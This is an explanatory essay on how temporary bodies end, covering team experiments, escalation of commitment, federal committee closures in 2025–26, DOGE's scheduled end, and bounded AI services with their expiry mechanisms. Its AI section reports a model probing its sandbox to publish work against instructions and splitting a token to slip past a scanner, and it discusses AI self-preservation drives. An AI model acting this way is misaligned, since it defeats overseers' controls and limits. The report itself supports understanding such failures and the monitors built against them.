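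Plasticity makes institutionalized termination less certain than it appeared in 1995. Ending a project when its task is complete works only if people can tell when that is, and the members of a flexible project may sincerely believe that its fifth task is part of the first. International lawyers decide whether an organization is the same one by looking at its membership and mandate from outside, whereas plasticity concerns what its members believe. In our tunnel example, the members of a task force that moved from inspecting tunnels to supervising repairs, and then to training railway staff, might never notice when it had finished. The minister would be more likely to notice if she had kept the original charter and compared the new work with it.

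The idea also shows why a rigid mandate isn't always best. If the inspectors find that most of the danger comes from old trains, a task force that may discuss only ventilation will finish on time, but its report will miss the main danger.

### How a short time frame changes a team's work

An end date might also change the quality of the work. *It's Only Temporary* (Bakker, Boroş and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 267 managers starting executive master's programs at a Dutch business school. The managers worked in 89 teams of three, and each team had 45 minutes to invent a campaign strategy for Google, with a budget and a newspaper-style advertisement.

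The two groups of teams differed only in how long they expected to work together. The researchers told half the teams that they would work together only for this task, and the others that they would stay together for the whole year of the program. Neither statement was true, as the researchers explained afterwards. They then asked the managers about their work and excluded five teams that had misunderstood how long they would stay together, which left 42 teams in each group.

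| Average team score | One-day teams | One-year teams | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the present | 2.48 | 2.31 | As expected |
| Absorption in the task | 3.48 | 3.72 | The opposite of what they expected |
| Reliance on quick rules of thumb | 2.96 | 2.84 | As expected, but weak |

The first two differences were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, which means that chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in twenty. The third was significant only at the 10 percent level. Each gap was under half a standard deviation, so the groups overlapped a great deal.

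The researchers had predicted that teams with a short future would become absorbed in the task because they had nothing else to think about. After seeing the result, they suggested that these teams concentrated on finishing, whereas the one-year teams paid more attention to how they worked. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it.

In both groups, teams with more conflict felt less united, but the link was weaker in the one-day teams, whose members expected never to meet again. People have more reason to mind a difficult colleague when they will be working together for a year.

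The questionnaires were not very reliable. Researchers measure how well the questions in a scale agree with each other, normally from 0 to 1, and many want at least 0.7. The scale for rules of thumb reached only 0.47, and the one for focus on the present reached 0.60. The experiment also did not compare the quality of the campaigns, so the one-day teams may have done equally good work.

The researchers also gave every team the same 45 minutes, so the study measured the effect of expecting to part separately from the effect of having little time. This may be the more useful measure for committees. Members of an advisory committee that its agency has renewed nine times probably expect a tenth renewal, and they will behave like people with a long future even if their charter runs out in six months.

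Bakker and colleagues connect the focus on the present with a familiar problem in project work, where teams break up before anybody records what they learned and the next team repeats their mistakes. This drawback of ending on time may also become an argument for not ending, because closing a task force loses its findings if only its members know them. A minister can avoid this by making the handover part of the task, with its own deadline.

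### Continuing a project that is failing

SEMATECH continued after a success, but psychologists have mostly studied why people persist with failures, which they call "escalation of commitment". This research began with an experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), in which 240 business students played an executive who had to divide research money between two divisions of a company.

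Half the students first chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million. The other half read that an earlier executive had made the choice. Some students in each half then read that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, and others that it had done badly. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

Students who had made the first choice themselves and then learned that it had turned out badly gave the same division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave it between $8 million and $10 million. Bad news had little effect on students who had inherited the decision, so the poor results alone did not cause the extra spending. Staw attributed it to self-justification, in which people who feel responsible for a loss put in more money in the hope of proving that they were right.

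Spending more on a failing project can be the right decision. Suppose a ministry has spent $8 million on a system that detects smoke in tunnels, and finishing it would cost another $3 million. If the finished system would be worth $5 million, the ministry should finish it, because it would end up $2 million better off than if it stopped now, even though the project as a whole would lose money. If the system would be worth only $2 million, the ministry should stop. The $8 million is a sunk cost, which can't be recovered in either case, so it should not affect the decision. In Staw's experiment, a weak division might have needed more research money, but students who had inherited the original funding choice gave it less than students who had made that choice themselves, though both groups read about the same weakness.

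Later experiments confirmed that past spending influences people's decisions. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined the results of 20 experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger when the imaginary project involved information technology. Software may be especially vulnerable because an unfinished program can look nearly complete for a long time. Self-justification is not the only possible cause. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* that researchers had proposed a variety of theories and numerous factors over 35 years but had done little to compare them systematically. They used a meta-analysis to make that comparison.

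Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, ran a similar exercise with 183 people, some deciding alone and some in groups. Groups also put more money into the first decision after bad news if they had made it themselves than if they had inherited it.

The obvious remedy is to have someone else decide whether to continue. Most of the evidence for it comes from role-playing students, so Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested it in a working organization in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*. Separating the first decision from later ones helped under some conditions. Reducing the personal risk of failure, another common recommendation, did not show the expected benefit. A new decision-maker may not be enough, though. In the experiments in *Vicarious Entrapment*, people who felt a psychological connection with the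 person who made the first decision put more money into that person's failing project.

The American rules on advisory committees come close to Staw's worst case, because the agency that wanted a committee also decides whether to renew it. The Texas sunset reviewers, by contrast, have no earlier choice of their own to defend. Lewis found that American agencies ended more often under a president of the other party. This is also consistent with new decision-makers feeling less need to justify old choices, though those presidents may simply have disagreed with what the agencies did.

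Escalation can't explain every long-lived body, because it requires someone to receive bad news and feel responsible for it. American agencies that renewed idle advisory committees, for example, were not defending a failure. The theory better fits a minister who has publicly announced a task force, appointed its members, and learned after two years that it has achieved little. She would be a poor judge of whether to extend it for another two years, and a successor from her own party who admired her might not be much better.

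## Federal committees closed in 2025 and 2026, and the temporary DOGE organization

For half a century, the agency that wanted an advisory committee usually decided whether to renew it, and nearly always did. In 2025 President Trump's White House made many of these decisions instead, and it had few earlier decisions of its own to defend. The government closed about 160 committees in the twelve months to 30 September 2025, about four times the yearly average since 1997. Trump also created the cost-cutting group known as DOGE, whose temporary organization legally ended on 4 July 2026, as scheduled. It had faded in practice months earlier, but some of its staff and work are still in the government.

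### The order of February 2025

Trump started the closures on 19 February with the White House's *Commencing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), an order that gave agency heads fourteen days to close six named committees, including one on foreign aid that dated from 1946 and a new one on long COVID. It also gave three of the President's assistants thirty days to name other "unnecessary" committees, without defining the word. Trump's 2019 order had required agencies to close a third of their committees and let them choose which. The 2025 order set no quota and moved much of the choice to the White House.

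The Department of Agriculture closed seven committees the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. The department first told James Benson, who works for a table grape supplier and sat on the fruit and vegetable committee, that it was closing every committee the law did not require. Later it said it could not afford his committee, which had cost $81,000 the year before, mostly for travel. Benson said the members would have met online.

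The Commerce Department closed fourteen committees on 28 February. In the public notice, the Secretary found that the purposes of all fourteen "have been fulfilled", but gave no evidence that any had finished its work. Federal regulations let an agency head end a committee on this ground, and it may have been true of some. But one was the 2030 Census Advisory Committee, and the census was still five years away. Others advised on marine fisheries, supply chains and economic statistics, which the department still works on.

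The Labor Department similarly told the technical advisers of the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they had completed their mission. Susan Houseman, who chaired the group, disagreed. The members had been helping the bureau modernize its surveys because fewer people were answering them, and that work was still going on.

### Twenty-two renewals in September 2025

On 29 September 2025, Trump renewed 22 presidential committees until 30 September 2027 (White House, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees*, 2025). Biden had renewed 37 two years earlier (Federal Register, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees and Amendments to Other Executive Orders*, 2023). Nineteen committees appear on both lists, so about 51 percent of those Biden renewed got another term. If the same share were renewed each time, a committee with two-year terms would last about four years on average.

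The committees still on the list include the President's Council on Sports, Fitness, and Nutrition, the descendant of the fitness council whose staff kept working without council meetings in the 1960s. The list no longer includes the board on satellite navigation or five committees that dealt with environmental justice or particular ethnic communities. Three committees are new. Trump had created one, the Religious Liberty Commission, earlier in 2025. The other two advise on national monuments that Biden proclaimed six days before he left office, which suggests that Trump's staff did not simply remove everything Biden had created. Like the 2023 order, this one gives no reasons for its choices.

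The Commerce Department reported that three presidential committees and one of its own ended on 30 September because the order had left them out. The two-year limit worked as intended here, since nobody had to find that the committees had fulfilled their purpose.

### How many committees closed

Bloomberg Law took its figure of about 160 closures from the General Services Administration's database in late October 2025 and called the data preliminary. The closures, six of which happened under Biden, came to about 15 percent of all committees. Congress had created more than 580 of the roughly 1,000 committees, and agencies can't close many of those on their own. That left perhaps 420 that agencies could close more easily. The closures equal about 38 percent of that number, slightly more than the third that Trump had demanded in 2019.

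*Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts 75 closures among the 273 committees at the Department of Health and Human Services. An analysis by the journal *Nature*, reprinted in *Scientific American* as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, counted 77. The difference means little, since Public Citizen's list includes two committees of the foreign aid agency and omits a committee on inherited disorders in newborns that its own text reports as closed.

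The largest partial count of committee closures comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has criticized them. It found 150 at science agencies in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, an NPR report from August 2026.

| Agencies covered | Period | Committees closed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government | Year to 30 September 2025 | About 160 (15%) |
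| Agencies with a science mission | Calendar year 2025 | 150 |
| Health and Human Services | Calendar year 2025 | 75 or 77 (over a quarter) |
| National Science Foundation | Calendar year 2025 | 14 of 52 |
| NASA | By April 2026 | 6 of 11 |
| Department of Energy | August 2025 | 6, later replaced by one |

The rows overlap because both larger totals include the health committees. The bottom four rows add up to 101 or 103, which fits *Nature*'s description of more than 100 closures. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 150 across more agencies. That is surprisingly close to the government-wide total of 160, which also includes committees closed by agencies with no science mission, such as the State Department. The most likely explanation is that the government-wide total kept rising after Bloomberg Law looked at the database.

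By July 2026 just over 750 committees existed at 51 agencies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. If about 1,000 existed at the start of 2025, the total has fallen by nearly 250, though part of that drop may come from how people count inactive committees. The Union had to do its own calculation because the federal database did not yet include terminations after 2024. An up-to-date public list was the clearest achievement of the 1972 Act, and it is now incomplete for the years when the numbers changed most.

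Bloomberg Law called the closures by far the biggest purge in nearly three decades of records. More committees, 233, ended in 1975, but agencies also created 272 that year. Bloomberg Law found only six new committees in 2025, compared with an average of 47 a year since 1997. The health department set up a Healthcare Advisory Committee in August 2025, but Public Citizen found no record that it had met by February 2026.

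### The case for closing them and the case against

The White House told NPR that the closed committees "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". Its spokesman Kush Desai told *Nature* that a glut of committees had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. A health department spokeswoman blamed the old committees for letting the United States remain the sickest developed country despite its spending on health care. Committees only advise, which limits their responsibility for the nation's health, but some of their own members might agree with her that they were ineffective.

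The administration had some grounds for its complaint. Agencies had closed an average of 39 committees a year since 1997, but they had not always identified the idle ones. In 1988, GAO found that agencies had recommended keeping every committee that had held no meetings in a year. Carrie Wolinetz, a former National Institutes of Health official who opposes how the administration carried out its closures, agrees that some panels become "vestiges" and that agencies should regularly check whether each is worth its cost.

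The savings are small, though. At the 2015 average of $364,000 a committee, closing 160 would save about $58 million a year, less than 0.001 percent of federal spending. The actual savings could be lower, because agencies have to pay for whatever replaces some of the committees.

Critics say the government has lost expertise it can't easily buy. An infection-control committee at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had issued 540 recommendations since 1991, and the agency had adopted 90 percent of them in its guidelines. When the committee closed in March 2025, its members were working on *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant fungus that spreads in hospitals. Hilary Babcock, a member, says the agency's own experts know the research literature but do not work in hospitals.

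They also object to the loss of openness. The health department held 91 open committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 255 a year over the previous ten years. Some advice has moved to groups outside the Act, which do not have to meet in public or balance their membership. The Food and Drug Administration held six "expert panels" between May 2025 and February 2026, and the public could not testify at the one on hormone therapy. The Energy Secretary chose five researchers who doubt the scientific consensus on climate change to review the subject in private, and in January 2026 a court ruled in favor of two groups that had sued over the review. These examples weaken the argument that officials had too many advisers, since the same officials were recruiting new ones.

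The long COVID committee does not fit either side's case well. The health department established it in 2023, and fourteen people had joined, including Netia McCray, a patient, and Alexandra Yonts, a pediatrician who treats children with the illness. A few months after joining, McCray got an email ending the committee immediately. It had cost very little and had never met, so the White House had no record from which to judge it ineffective. But closing it also took away no advice that doctors were already using. The department under Biden bears some responsibility too, because it took well over a year to get the committee ready to meet.

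Under the need test, the long COVID committee should probably have stayed open. In September 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, convened two roundtables on long COVID, one for patients and one for researchers. He evidently thought the government needed to hear from the same kinds of people, but a roundtable has no charter, published minutes or duty to report.

### Whether the closed committees were the obsolete ones

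Agencies had recommended keeping roughly fifty of the committees that closed, almost a third of the total. The State Department had argued that nobody else could do the work of a council on American schools overseas, which closed in its fifty-eighth year. The Transportation Department had wanted to keep a panel in which battery companies and aircraft makers discussed the fire risk of lithium batteries. But agencies had also recommended keeping idle committees, so their recommendations are weak evidence of which committees the country needed.

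A better test is whether the work stopped. At the National Institutes of Health, which accounted for 49 of the health department's closures, most of the closed committees reviewed grant applications. The agency still awards grants, so the applications still need review. Much of that work went to temporary panels run by a central review office. According to Bloomberg Law, the Act does not cover these panels. Christoph Buettner may be attached to the old arrangement, but he led one of the old committees and now leads one of the new panels, and he says the loss in review quality outweighs the savings.

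The Energy Department's closures included the panel on high-energy physics, which dated from the 1960s. A single Office of Science Advisory Committee now covers that field along with biology, computing and others. It first met in March 2026, seven months after the closures. Its chair, the physicist Persis Drell, says she understands researchers' concerns and wants to show that the committee is listening. Merging six panels may spare officials some duplication, but members will now advise on fields outside their own, such as a physicist on genomes, and fewer of them will have the expertise to identify a bad proposal in any one field.

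Some closures look justified. The Food and Drug Administration said it closed its Arthritis Advisory Committee because the committee had met infrequently, and Public Citizen's table shows no meetings from 2020 to 2024. Arthritis is very common, but the agency had evidently been approving drugs for it without the committee.

Public Citizen lists more than two dozen health committees that are administratively inactive but still legally exist, including a hospital council from 1946 and a council on aging from 1973. Agencies generally need Congress to end a committee of this kind, as the Food and Drug Administration found when it recommended closing its inactive panel on risk communication. The White House set out to remove useless committees, but it removed many working ones and left most of the dormant ones in place.

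Officials also disabled committees without closing them. The Homeland Security Department dismissed every member of its advisory boards on the day Trump took office, and about a dozen boards still had no members that autumn. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which Congress authorized to recommend medical screening, had not met for more than a year by July 2026. Kennedy replaced all 17 members of the main vaccine committee, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked his choices. These bodies have lawful mandates and pass the date test, but some no longer do the work they were created to do.

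The evidence suggests that the closures had more to do with political turnover, which also makes agencies more likely to be closed, than with a search for obsolete bodies. Project 2025, the conservative Heritage Foundation's governing plan for the new president, had singled out panels on racial equity at the Treasury and the Census Bureau, and both closed. Political targeting doesn't explain the closure of the grape growers' committee, which had no obvious political enemies. Brian Feinstein, who studies such panels at the University of Pennsylvania, finds the closures puzzling because conservative presidents have often used advisory committees to bring in their own experts.

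A future president would need time to restore these committees. Glen Staszewski, a law professor, points out that each would have to go through the Act's process for new committees, whereas closing it took one decision.

### DOGE as a temporary organization

The U.S. Code separately defines a temporary organization as one that a law or executive order sets up for a specific period of no more than three years to perform a specific study or other project. The organization must end when the project is complete or when a condition related to its completion occurs.

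Temporary organization status makes hiring easier. The head of a temporary organization may take on short-term staff and volunteers, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*. Under the personnel rules in vLex's *Excepted service*, the head can appoint people for up to three years without the usual competition, and extend an appointment by up to two more. Permanent civil servants who transfer in with their agency's approval can have a right to return to a career job. This right should make closure easier because the staff who hold it have jobs to go back to, but outside recruits have no government job waiting for them.

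On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed an order renaming the U.S. Digital Service, which had improved government websites and technology since the Obama years, as the U.S. DOGE Service. The order also created the U.S. DOGE Service Temporary Organization inside it and set that organization to end on 4 July 2026, after about half the time the law allows. DOGE teams also worked in the agencies. People used "DOGE" (the Department of Government Efficiency) for all of these, but the order set an end date only for the temporary organization.

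| Part of DOGE | End date | After 4 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary Organization | 4 July 2026 | Ended |
| U.S. DOGE Service | None | Still operating, mainly on government technology |
| Teams in agencies | The Environmental Protection Agency's agreement ran to 4 July 2026, with an option to extend | Many members gone; some hold other government posts |

Trump put two businessmen, Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy, in charge of DOGE, and Musk promised that its last step would be "to delete itself". He also promised to cut federal spending by $2 trillion, a target later reduced to $1 trillion. DOGE claimed savings of $215 billion, well short of that target, and the receipts on its website covered about 30 percent of the claimed amount, according to MeriTalk's *White House Does Not Plan Final DOGE Report As Agency Nears End*. A savings target could not have triggered DOGE's closure anyway,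 because a government can always find something else to cut.

### Three possible end dates

One of three possible end dates for DOGE is May 2025, when Musk's 130 days as a special government employee ran out and he left. Ramaswamy had left almost immediately, but Musk had given the group much of its power over agency heads.

In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" and was no longer a centralized entity, as PYMNTS reported in *DOGE Disbands With 8 Months Remaining in Charter*. He later said that its principles were alive and well, even if it might not have central leadership. The day the Reuters report appeared, DOGE's social media account announced that agencies had cancelled 78 contracts in just over a week, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOGE closes eight months early, but principles remain 'alive and well'*.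 In December, two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE was still active. Kupor probably meant that DOGE had lost its headquarters, while the employees saw people still working in their own agencies.

The temporary DOGE organization legally ended on Saturday, 4 July 2026. DOGE posted that its "formal mission" was over but that the effort to eliminate waste would continue. The headline of Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026) suggests that the site went offline, but the article reports that the savings page still showed $215 billion on Sunday, 5 July. On 2 July, *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) had reported that the White House would not say whether DOGE would officially close. In a report to Congress on 5 August, the GAO (2026) confirmed that the temporary organization had terminated on 4 July under the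 terms of the order.

Trump could have signed another order to continue DOGE within the three-year limit, but he had little reason to. Musk had left, and most of the staff who wanted to continue had found other places to work. DOGE ended on schedule, and nobody tried to keep it open.

### What continued after the date

The U.S. DOGE Service moved back toward its pre-2025 work. Its acting head, Amy Gleason, told a conference in June that it was largely continuing the Digital Service's mission. FedScoop reported that it was adding staff in April, and the White House asked Congress for $35 million to run it the next year. This part of DOGE is still needed because agencies still have old computer systems.

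Former DOGE members have stayed in government because they and their allies have an interest in the project. In July 2026 a *Washington Post* analysis, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026), found that nearly two dozen people whom DOGE had hired or vetted still worked in government. Gavin Kliger had become the Pentagon's chief data officer. Jeremy Lewin, who oversaw much of the dismantling of the foreign aid agency, now directs the State Department's aid programs. These are ordinary government posts that are not tied to DOGE's end date.

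DOGE's closest successor is the National Design Studio, which redesigns government websites and has about 100 people. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb who worked for DOGE, leads it, and its chief engineer is Edward Coristine, who joined DOGE at 19. Two people close to DOGE called the studio its spiritual successor. The studio's work is much narrower than DOGE's and doesn't include cutting budgets, so it would count as a new organization under the international lawyers' rule. Like DOGE, it is a temporary organization, but it operates under a separate order.

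Some of DOGE's tasks passed to permanent offices. The Office of Personnel Management is still digitizing federal retirement records, which the government stores in a mine in Pennsylvania. DOGE engineers built a website to replace the paper forms, and at the end of June 2026 the agency announced that it would send no more paper to the mine. Agencies are reversing some of the cuts and rehiring staff.

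DOGE's current access to data is harder to establish. Its members had gained access to Social Security records that cover nearly every American. Judge Ellen Hollander restricted that access in the spring of 2025, and the Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three that June while the case continued, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down* (2026). The administration has since told the court that every DOGE member has left the Social Security Administration. The plaintiffs answer that two senior officials there are DOGE personnel, one because he had identified himself that way and the other because he had fought to get DOGE members into the databases. Both sides may have the facts right but define membership differently, since nobody published a list of who belonged to DOGE.

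GAO tried to compile a list of DOGE personnel and identified 206 people. It obtained ethics, training or disclosure records for only 64 of them, FedScoop reported, and ten agencies provided some of the information late or not at all. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress on 30 June that he had no plans for a closing report on DOGE's results. A congressional study commission, by contrast, normally has to deliver a final report before it ends.

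More than a dozen lawsuits over DOGE's work were still pending when it closed, according to People Matters' *After a year of federal workforce cuts, Elon Musk's DOGE shuts down* (2026). In the Social Security case, the government asked Judge Hollander to dismiss the claims because DOGE would not exist after 4 July. She refused on 26 June, writing that the organization "cannot escape responsibility for the conduct it undertook while it existed". The Office of Government Ethics, which supervises ethics programs in the executive branch, told GAO that it does not plan to review the DOGE Service's ethics program in the next four years, because the temporary organization within the Service has ended.

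## AI systems built for one task, 2019 to 2026

The temporary part of DOGE closed on its scheduled date while a court was still hearing arguments about who had kept access to Social Security records. Companies face a smaller version of this problem whenever they give a job to an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to edit files, run commands and take other actions without a person approving each one. A task-scoped AI system has one bounded task, and its operators intend it to stop running and lose its access when that task ends. The program usually stops, but the accounts, timers and files it created can remain.

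### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) building even very advanced AI out of systems that each do a limited task. He wrote it at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University. At the time, many AI risk researchers pictured a single machine that would improve itself, learn to do almost anything and pursue its own goals in the world. Drexler instead expected a large collection of services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Together they could do whatever the single machine could, including developing new services.

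Drexler's main example is translation. A user submits a sentence, the system returns it in another language, and the task is over. A better translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would end at the same point. Building the translator is a separate task for a separate system. He divided the upkeep in the same way, into consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, checking quality, and making upgrades, and argued that each of these jobs also has natural limits.

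This comes close to the institutionalized termination of a film company, except that no crew has to expect the ending.

### Why a bounded service need not try to continue

Drexler was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays in existence, keeps its goals intact and gains intelligence, technology and resources. Even a narrow goal can lead an agent to pursue these intermediate ones. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had pointed out that a machine meant to play the best possible game of chess could have a use for every computer in the world.

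Drexler accepted this reasoning for goals that concern the indefinite future, but denied that it covers most practical work. His argument runs as follows:

1. Existing next week helps a system only if its goal depends on something that happens next week.
2. A translation is complete within seconds, and nothing that happens later can improve it.
3. Any effort the translator put into its own survival would therefore use time and computing power without producing a better sentence.
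4. Developers who train systems to be quick and cheap will tend to remove such effort, just as a designer who wants a faster racing car leaves out the passenger seats.

According to Drexler, even a highly intelligent system can have a goal that ends the same day. This follows from Bostrom's own argument that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

The argument depends on the task having a real end, so the wording of the mandate matters as much for an AI system as for a task force. "Translate this letter" has an end, but "keep our customers satisfied" does not, and neither does the mandate to "advise on tunnel safety". The argument also depends on developers penalizing the system for side effects and for the resources it uses, because rewarding only results gives it no incentive to be economical.

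Drexler did not claim that services would always disappear when their work was over. Useful software tends to last because people keep it running. He compared this to a tropism, such as a plant's growth towards light, because the software needs no will of its own. Idle advisory committees lasted in a similar way. Drexler also thought it natural for organizations that use AI services to pursue survival and resources themselves. He saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he wanted more research on when connected services might begin to behave like a single agent.

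### The case for long-running agents

The main objection is that people will prefer agents that keep working, because they are more useful. Some years before Drexler's report, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made a version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, against AI that only gives advice and leaves the action to people. Gwern pointed out that a driver would rather arrive without driving than get good directions.

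Gwern also used Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a machine works on a job for fifty minutes and a person then spends ten minutes approving the result. If the machine becomes ten times as fast, the job takes fifteen minutes instead of sixty, a fourfold improvement. If the company also drops the approval, the job takes five minutes, a twelvefold one. The faster the machine gets, the larger the proportional gain from removing the person.

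Drexler's services can act as well as advise, so this is not a direct objection to him. A bounded service could book a flight and stop. But if a person has to start each new task, waiting for that person slows the work, and an agent that moves on to the next task by itself has an advantage.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the proposal with Drexler, criticized it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that separate services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do everything. He doubted that the services could keep up with a unified agent after that, because many complex tasks do not divide neatly. His example was writing the comments themselves, which required him to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how several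 services would share that work.

If a task can be divided, a system has to assign the parts and combine the results. Ngo expected this coordinator to need broad knowledge of the world and no limit on how long it could run, because it would have to carry out and monitor long plans. The arrangement would resemble a permanent ministry that keeps creating temporary task forces, each of which could close on schedule. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the coordinator out of bounded services too, in which case they disagreed about how well it would perform.

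Ngo and Drexler also disagreed about how long people would remain in charge. Ngo thought a company would eventually have no reason to keep a chief executive who couldn't improve on an AI system's strategy. Drexler expected senior people to keep making strategic decisions, because quality matters more than speed there and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer excellent options. That is plausible for a merger but less so for the thousands of small decisions in a software project, since few managers want to approve each one.

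Drexler has kept his position, writing in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that people can direct very capable AI through structured workflows "without autonomous agents pursuing their own agendas". In *Import AI 441*, Jack Clark (2026) credited him with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one inscrutable agent. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such services. Others think Drexler has underrated the demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. A summary of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he has underexplored.

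### How long agents now work

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few long tasks, and it described the figures it published in June for a newer OpenAI model as not robust. The measure reflects the difficulty of the work, so a model might finish a 16-hour task in one hour, or run for three days and fail.

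In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the actions of its long-running models may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". One such model, in limited use inside the company, had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about distances between points.

Stored memory and scheduled runs, both common features, let an agent's work continue after a run ends. Stored memory lets an agent save notes and read them in its next run. OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2024. Scheduled runs start an agent at a set time, unattended, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in January 2025. Drexler had suggested using fixed copies of a system that remember nothing between problems, and restarting them from a saved state to control what they retain. An agent that runs every morning and reads the previous day's notes can work on the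 same thing for years even if each run lasts less than ten minutes, much like a committee on two-year terms whose members expect another term.

OpenAI found that its model's persistence caused trouble as well as good results. In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement. It had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its work publicly.

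In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token to fetch other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Its comments to the user openly described this as a way around the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and changed its controls. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained this one to remember them. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause a run and alert the user, who can investigate and let the model continue.

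OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new controls, which caught considerably more of the bad behavior. The company judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. All of this comes from OpenAI's account of its own model, and outsiders can't check how many runs it examined or how it decided what was minor.

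### Time limits, tokens and leases

Engineers had ways of making software stop long before AI agents existed, and three of them work much like an expiry date.

The simplest way to stop an agent is a running-time limit. An operator sets a limit of, say, four hours, and a separate supervising program shuts the agent down when the time is up, whether or not it has finished. The advantage, as with the two-year limit on advisory committees, is that nobody has to judge whether the agent is still useful. But the supervisor stops only the programs it is watching, so a job the agent has scheduled on another machine will still run. A hard stop can also leave work half done, with some files changed and others not, so careful operators have the agent save its progress as it works.

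An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to a service in place of a password. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs access to accounts, it works like this:

1. A person approves the agent's access to a particular service, such as a store of program code, and decides what the agent may do there.
2. A server issues an access token with a short life, often about an hour.
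3. The agent attaches the token to every request, and the service checks that the token is still valid and covers the request.
4. After the hour, the service refuses.
5. If the server also issued a refresh token, the agent exchanges it for a new access token, without asking the person again.

The fifth step can undo the fourth, because a refresh token renews one-hour access every hour without anyone seeing it. This saves people from approving the same access repeatedly, but an operator who wants the access to end also has to set an expiry date on the refresh token or cancel it when the task is over.

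The third method is the lease, which Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University described in *Leases* (1989), a paper about computers that share files. Each computer keeps its own copy of a file so that it doesn't have to contact the central server for every read. Before anyone changes the file, the server has to make sure that no computer will go on using an old copy, so it contacts every computer that holds one and waits for a reply. A computer that has crashed can't reply, so the server could wait forever.

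In Gray and Cheriton's design, the server gives a computer a lease on its copy of a file for a short term, such as ten seconds. A computer that still needs the file asks for an extension before the lease ends. If the computer crashes, it sends no request, the lease runs out, and the server waits a few seconds at most. The two machines' clocks must roughly agree, or the computer might keep using its copy after the lease has ended by the server's clock. Shorter leases allow faster recovery from a crash but require more renewal messages. Similarly, a government that shortened its committees' terms from two years to six months could end committees sooner but would have more paperwork.

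Engineers now use leases for many things besides files, including rented computers and temporary passwords. If an agent rents a computer on a thirty-minute lease and then crashes, the computer returns to the pool within half an hour, without anyone having to keep a list of abandoned machines.

A lease shows only that its holder is still running. A program stuck in a loop can renew its lease every thirty minutes for a year, and so can an agent whose task finished in the first week. When renewal is automatic, each renewal is almost certain, so by the renewal arithmetic the expected life has no useful limit. Someone other than the agent has to approve at least some of the renewals to catch an agent that is no longer needed.

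### A bug fix and what it leaves behind

Suppose a wholesaler's billing program makes one-cent rounding errors on some invoices. On 5 October 2026 an engineer gives the problem to an AI agent, with a four-hour limit and an access token that lasts four hours. The agent finds and fixes the fault and stops after three hours.

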